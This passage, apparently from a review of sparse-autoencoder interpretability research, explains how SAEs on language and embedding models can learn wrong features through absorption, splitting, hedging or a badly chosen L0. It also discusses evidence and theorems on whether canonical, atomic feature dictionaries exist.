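Fel and colleagues tested correctness more directly. They made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, passed the collages through image models, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations, with one unit per object in the set. They then measured how accurately the best single unit for each object indicated whether that object was present. Archetypal SAEs averaged 94% to 96%, depending on the image model, and standard SAEs 80% to 83%. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set, so the standard SAEs had learned rather little about individual objects. Brzozowski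 and Chung's objection concerns agreement between seeds, and they did not repeat this test. The archetypal restriction may therefore help an SAE find the right features even though it does not make separate runs converge.

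## Sparse codes with the wrong features

In the example with two independent sources, L1 favoured the wrong axes only when the sources were active too often. But if one feature never occurs without another, a sparsity penalty can favour the wrong units no matter how rare the features are.

### Why merging features lowers the penalty

Let P and C be perpendicular feature directions of length one, and suppose C occurs only with P. For instance, P could be "starts with S" and C the word "short". Every input that contains either feature is then P or P + C. An SAE with the true atoms, P and C, reconstructs every input exactly, but so does an SAE with P and the merged atom (P + C)/√2, which also has length one.

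| Input | True atoms: L1 | True atoms: L0 | P and merged atom: L1 | P and merged atom: L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P + C | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

The merged dictionary has lower L1 and L0 on every input that contains C and the same values on all other inputs, so both penalties favour it however often C occurs. But the P unit is now inactive whenever C is present, even though P is present too. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this fault absorption in *A is for Absorption*, because the unit for the specific feature absorbs the direction of the general one.

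A one-pass encoder can produce this code without biases. If the P unit has encoder weights P − C, its pre-activation is 1 on the input P and 0 on P + C. Chanin and colleagues also considered partial absorption, with encoder weights P − δC for the first unit and an atom C + δP for the second. Reconstruction stays perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, and the L1 penalty on P + C is 2 − δ. Some of that saving comes from the second atom growing longer. With atoms of length one, the penalty is

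(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which still falls all the way from 2 to 1.41. Gradient descent can therefore move from the true features to the merged ones without ever increasing the loss.

Chanin and colleagues trained an L1-penalised SAE with four units on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, each unit learned one of them. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the first unit did not activate on inputs that contained both, and the second unit's atom became a mixture of the two features. The units for the other two features did not change.

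Absorption became partial under less tidy conditions. In one test, the second feature occurred without the first 5% of the time, and the first feature's unit had an activation of 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. In another, the strength of the first feature varied. Its unit had an activation of 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and was inactive when the first feature's strength dropped to 0.75.

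### Absorption in language models

Spelling is a good test because the correct answer is known for every word. In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a unit that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision, the share of a unit's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of the relevant inputs that activate it. The unit did not activate on "short", while another unit for variants of that word did.

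The "short" unit's atom was only about a fifth as similar as the S unit's atom to the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe. But the "short" unit's activation was about five times as large, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Chanin and colleagues showed that the "short" unit carried the spelling information by setting it to zero. This greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect when they first removed the probe's direction from the unit's atom.

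"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including those trained with L1, TopK and JumpReLU. In Gemma Scope, absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The paper's count is probably too low, because it includes only words on which the main units do not activate at all and one other unit has a much larger effect than the rest.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) questions whether the absorbing unit is a narrower version of the general one. Among 7,067 absorbing units in 31 SAEs, none responded only to a subset of its parent unit's inputs. In one example, the unit for S had a recall of 0.77, and a unit for words starting with "st" was active on some of the words the S unit missed. The finding is partly true by definition, since an absorbing unit is active on inputs where its parent is not. The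 narrower feature can still be a subset of the broader one even when the units do not follow that pattern. More usefully, the paper reports that each absorbing unit accounted for only about 1% of the words its parent missed, so repairing a few units would not close the gaps.

A penalty can also remove the specific features and keep the general one. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied families such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as children, under a penalty of λ per active unit. With k children active, separate child units have a penalty of kλ. A single shared unit has a penalty of only λ but leaves an error of α²k, where α is the size of what distinguishes each child. The shared unit has the lower total loss when

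λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two active children and 0.33 with four. Zhang calls this absorption too, although here the general unit replaces the specific ones. Unlike the merged dictionary above, this replacement lowers the sparsity penalty by reducing accuracy.

### Splitting and hedging

Splitting occurs when one broad unit in a smaller SAE becomes several narrower units in a larger SAE. Bricken and colleagues first described it. One of their units for base64 text split into three, one for letters, one for digits and one for ordinary text encoded in base64.

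Chanin and colleagues measured splitting by predicting a word's first letter from the best k units, and counted a split if adding one more unit raised F1 by more than 0.03. In one SAE, the letter L had separate units for upper and lower case, and using both clearly improved the prediction. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs. Splits are fairly harmless, because the narrower units together still cover the broad feature and a researcher can find them. Absorption is harder to notice, because the broad unit still exists and seems to work.

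*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with fewer units than there are true features mixes correlated features together, and that the reconstruction error, rather than the sparsity penalty, causes this hedging.

An SAE with one unit, no biases and no penalty can still mix two features in one atom. Suppose half of the inputs are P and half are P + C. If the unit's atom is P, the SAE misses C and the average squared error is 0.5. The best atom is 0.85P + 0.53C, which lowers the error to 0.19. This atom adds some C to every reconstruction, even when the input has none, because small errors on all inputs add up to less squared error than large errors on half of them.

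| Fault | What the SAE learns | Main cause | Effect of adding units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Several narrow units in place of a broad one | A larger dictionary, especially with a low L0 | More splitting |
| Absorption | A broad unit with gaps, and narrow units that contain its direction | The sparsity penalty, when one feature implies another | More absorption in Gemma Scope |
| Hedging | Units that mix correlated features | The reconstruction error, when there are too few units | Less hedging |

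Since adding units reduces hedging but can increase absorption, changing the width alone may exchange one fault for the other.

### Too few or too many active units

*Sparse but Wrong* shows that an SAE with enough units can still mix features if too few units can be active at once. Its first artificial dataset had five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, f₀, was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE started from the correct dictionary but had an L0 of 1.8, and training added a positive component of f₀ to each of the other four features' atoms. When f₀ was negatively correlated with the other features, the added component was negative.

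A simplified case shows why the mixing can be positive or negative. Suppose f₀ has no unit of its own, and the decoder's offset supplies its average strength of 0.4. If f₀ is present in 70% of the inputs that contain f₁, adding 0.3 of f₀ to the atom for f₁ minimises the error. If f₀ is present in only 10% of them, the best amount is −0.3. Most concepts in language rarely occur together, so negative mixing could be widespread. *Sparse but Wrong* gives the example of a unit for French poetry whose atom contains a negative Harry Potter component.

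A larger dataset had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 mixed features in every unit, most severely in the units for common features. With an L0 of 18, the SAE still mixed features, but many units were correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had 4.88. The paper proves that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. On plots of reconstruction against L0, the usual way to compare SAE designs, the correct dictionary would therefore rank below an incorrect one.

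The direction in which L0 changes during training matters too. The SAE learned the correct features when L0 started at 20 and fell to 11, but many units stayed wrong when it started at 2 and rose to 11. This supports starting with a weak penalty and strengthening it, as Anthropic did in 2024 by raising λ from zero.

To find the right L0 without knowing the features, *Sparse but Wrong* proposes training SAEs at a range of L0 values and computing the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of atoms in each one. This average should be higher when atoms contain parts of the same features. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0. JumpReLU SAEs also stayed close to the true L0 over a wide range of penalty strengths.

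For SAEs with 32,768 units on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 tests of how well a few units predict known concepts also peaked at an L0 near 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, which would be too low by these measures.

The evidence for an L0 of 200 is suggestive but not conclusive. Some similarity curves were nearly flat over a wide range, so the paper recommends the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. At an L0 of 750, the budget seemed too high for some units and too low for others. The measure also assumes that the true features point in nearly unrelated directions, which would not hold for units that tile a curve. The best value depends on the test, too. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the first-letter units had their highest F1 at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier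 layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones.

### No canonical dictionary size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by moving units from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method called stitching. The SAEs were trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and had between 768 and 98,304 units. Units whose atoms had a similarity below 0.7 to every atom in the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so they carried information that it lacked. Compared with the 768-unit SAE, the 1,536-unit SAE had 657 such units, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding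 units with a close match usually made reconstruction worse unless they replaced their counterparts, because the SAE otherwise represented the same information twice.

One way to test whether an SAE's atoms can be broken down further is to train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on them. A meta-SAE with 2,304 units, trained on the atoms of an SAE with 49,152 units, used about four units to reconstruct each atom. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others. A language model given only the descriptions of an atom's components picked the right description of the original unit from five options 73% of the time. The components also resembled the units of ordinary SAEs of similar size to the meta-SAE.

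Leask and colleagues attribute these combinations to the sparsity penalty. If images show one of three shapes in one of three colours, six units can describe them with two active at a time. With nine units, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one needs to be active. The saving is the same as for P and C, but here neither feature implies the other. A larger dictionary has room for the extra combinations, so its units can be less atomic than those of a smaller one.

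The stitching result is good evidence that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. The evidence about atomicity is weaker, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms. All eight GPT-2 SAEs had an average L0 between 35 and 44, even though the largest had 128 times as many units as the smallest. If this L0 was too low, the combined units might result from that choice rather than from a limit of SAEs.

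### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that true features exist and that larger SAEs recover more of them. They assume an exact form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which there are M features, at most K are active at once, and the feature directions satisfy a restricted isometry condition.

The first theorem compares this dictionary with others that reproduce every vector exactly and satisfy the same condition. Each of them must use at least K atoms on some inputs. A dictionary with exactly M atoms and at most K active must be the true one, apart from the order of its atoms. A dictionary with fewer than M atoms must use at least 2K on some inputs. Older uniqueness results fixed the number of atoms and the maximum number active in advance. This theorem also rules out many dictionaries of other sizes, but not every dictionary with more than M atoms.

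The theorem assumes that every set of K features occurs together, with strengths that vary freely. The varying strengths rule out the "blue square" solution, because an atom for blue squares fixes the ratio of blue to square and can't reproduce other ratios. The theorem also doesn't cover hierarchies like P and C, because some of the sets it requires contain C without P.

The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers SAEs that are too small to hold every feature. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain feature i, and T(m) the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. An SAE with m units recovers every feature for which

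pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where the constant C depends on neither m nor M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the SAE recovers more of the common features. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Exactly K features are present in every input, and the SAE can use up to K units.
- Training gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible reconstruction error.
- No feature always accompanies another.
- The strengths of the features present vary over the whole range from 0 to 1, in every combination.

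The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the number of recovered features grows only as the square root of m. The constant C is also so large that, with K = 32, the values chosen in the proof require T(m) to be below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a real SAE that leaves any features out. It explains why recovery might happen but can't be used to predict how much recovery to expect.

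A third theorem allows hierarchies in which each parent has two children, and exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. A large enough SAE then has separate units for the parent and each child, each active when its feature is present. The theorem does not guarantee that the children's atoms have the right directions.

This result seems to contradict the finding that absorption lowers the loss, but the assumptions differ. Suppose an input contains P with strength a and C with strength b. The merged dictionary represents it as

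aP + bC = (a − b)P + √2·b·(P + C)/√2

If C is stronger than P, a − b is negative, and a unit can't have a negative activation. The third theorem assumes that children are sometimes stronger than their parents, so full absorption would cause errors. In the artificial data of Chanin and colleagues, both features usually had strength 1, so one active unit was enough to represent both. It is an open question which assumption fits language models better. The theorem also limits the number of active units instead of using an L1 penalty. The merged code still has the lower L1 norm whenever a is at least b.

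### Features that persist and features that return

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units and raised k from 32 to 128 as the SAEs grew. They counted an atom as persistent if every larger SAE had a one-to-one match for it with a similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with 4,096 units, 73% of atoms persisted for Google's Gemini model and 69% for NVIDIA's Nemotron model. With 32,768 units, the figures were 49% and 39%.

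Differences in random seed account for much of the shortfall. Two Gemini SAEs of the same size but with different seeds shared 87% of their atoms at 4,096 units and 54% at 32,768. Since changing the seed alone replaced nearly half of the atoms at the larger size, a persistence of 49% is close to the most that this comparison could show. Common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. SAEs with 16,384 units trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their atoms, while principal components fitted to the same collections shared at most 15%.

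The results for embedding models still fall well short of the idealised case. In simulations with exactly eight features per input and k = 8, more than 90% of units had a match in every larger SAE, when matched by their activations at a stricter threshold of 0.8. In the embedding models, 60% to 66% of the units in a 4,096-unit SAE had a match in every larger SAE at a threshold of 0.7. The theory does not explain what the remaining units represent. Persistence also does not prove that a unit is correct, since a merged unit like "sidewalktree" could persist too.

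Words starting with "a" are an example of how a lost feature can return. The table gives the recall of the best "a" unit in the Gemini SAEs on four groups of words.

| Units | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The SAE with 2,048 units had separate units for "ab", "ap" and "as", and their atoms contained part of the "a" direction, as in absorption. In the SAE with 131,072 units, one unit again responded to nearly all words starting with "a". Across three sets of hierarchical labels (word beginnings, places and species), the two largest SAEs had the highest average F1 at every level.

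But the largest SAE also had four times as many active units. When Peng and colleagues raised k to 128 in the smaller SAEs to match, the dip in the middle disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too small a k, which agrees with *Sparse but Wrong*. The return of the "a" unit is therefore better evidence that k matters than that size helps.

Raising k kept broad features intact but made the dictionary less stable across sizes. In the Gemini SAE with 4,096 units, changing k from 32 to 128 cut the share of persistent atoms from 73% to 59%. The theory, which assumes that K is known, does not explain how to make this tradeoff.

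The theory is compatible with Leask and colleagues' finding that small SAEs are incomplete, because it predicts that they miss the rarer features. The disagreement is over whether large SAEs contain atomic units. Peng and colleagues expect combined units to break up when both the dictionary and k are large enough, but they tested embedding models, not GPT-2. Training meta-SAEs on large GPT-2 dictionaries with a range of k would test this directly. If too small a k causes the combinations, the atom for Einstein should contain less of the science and Germany directions as k rises.
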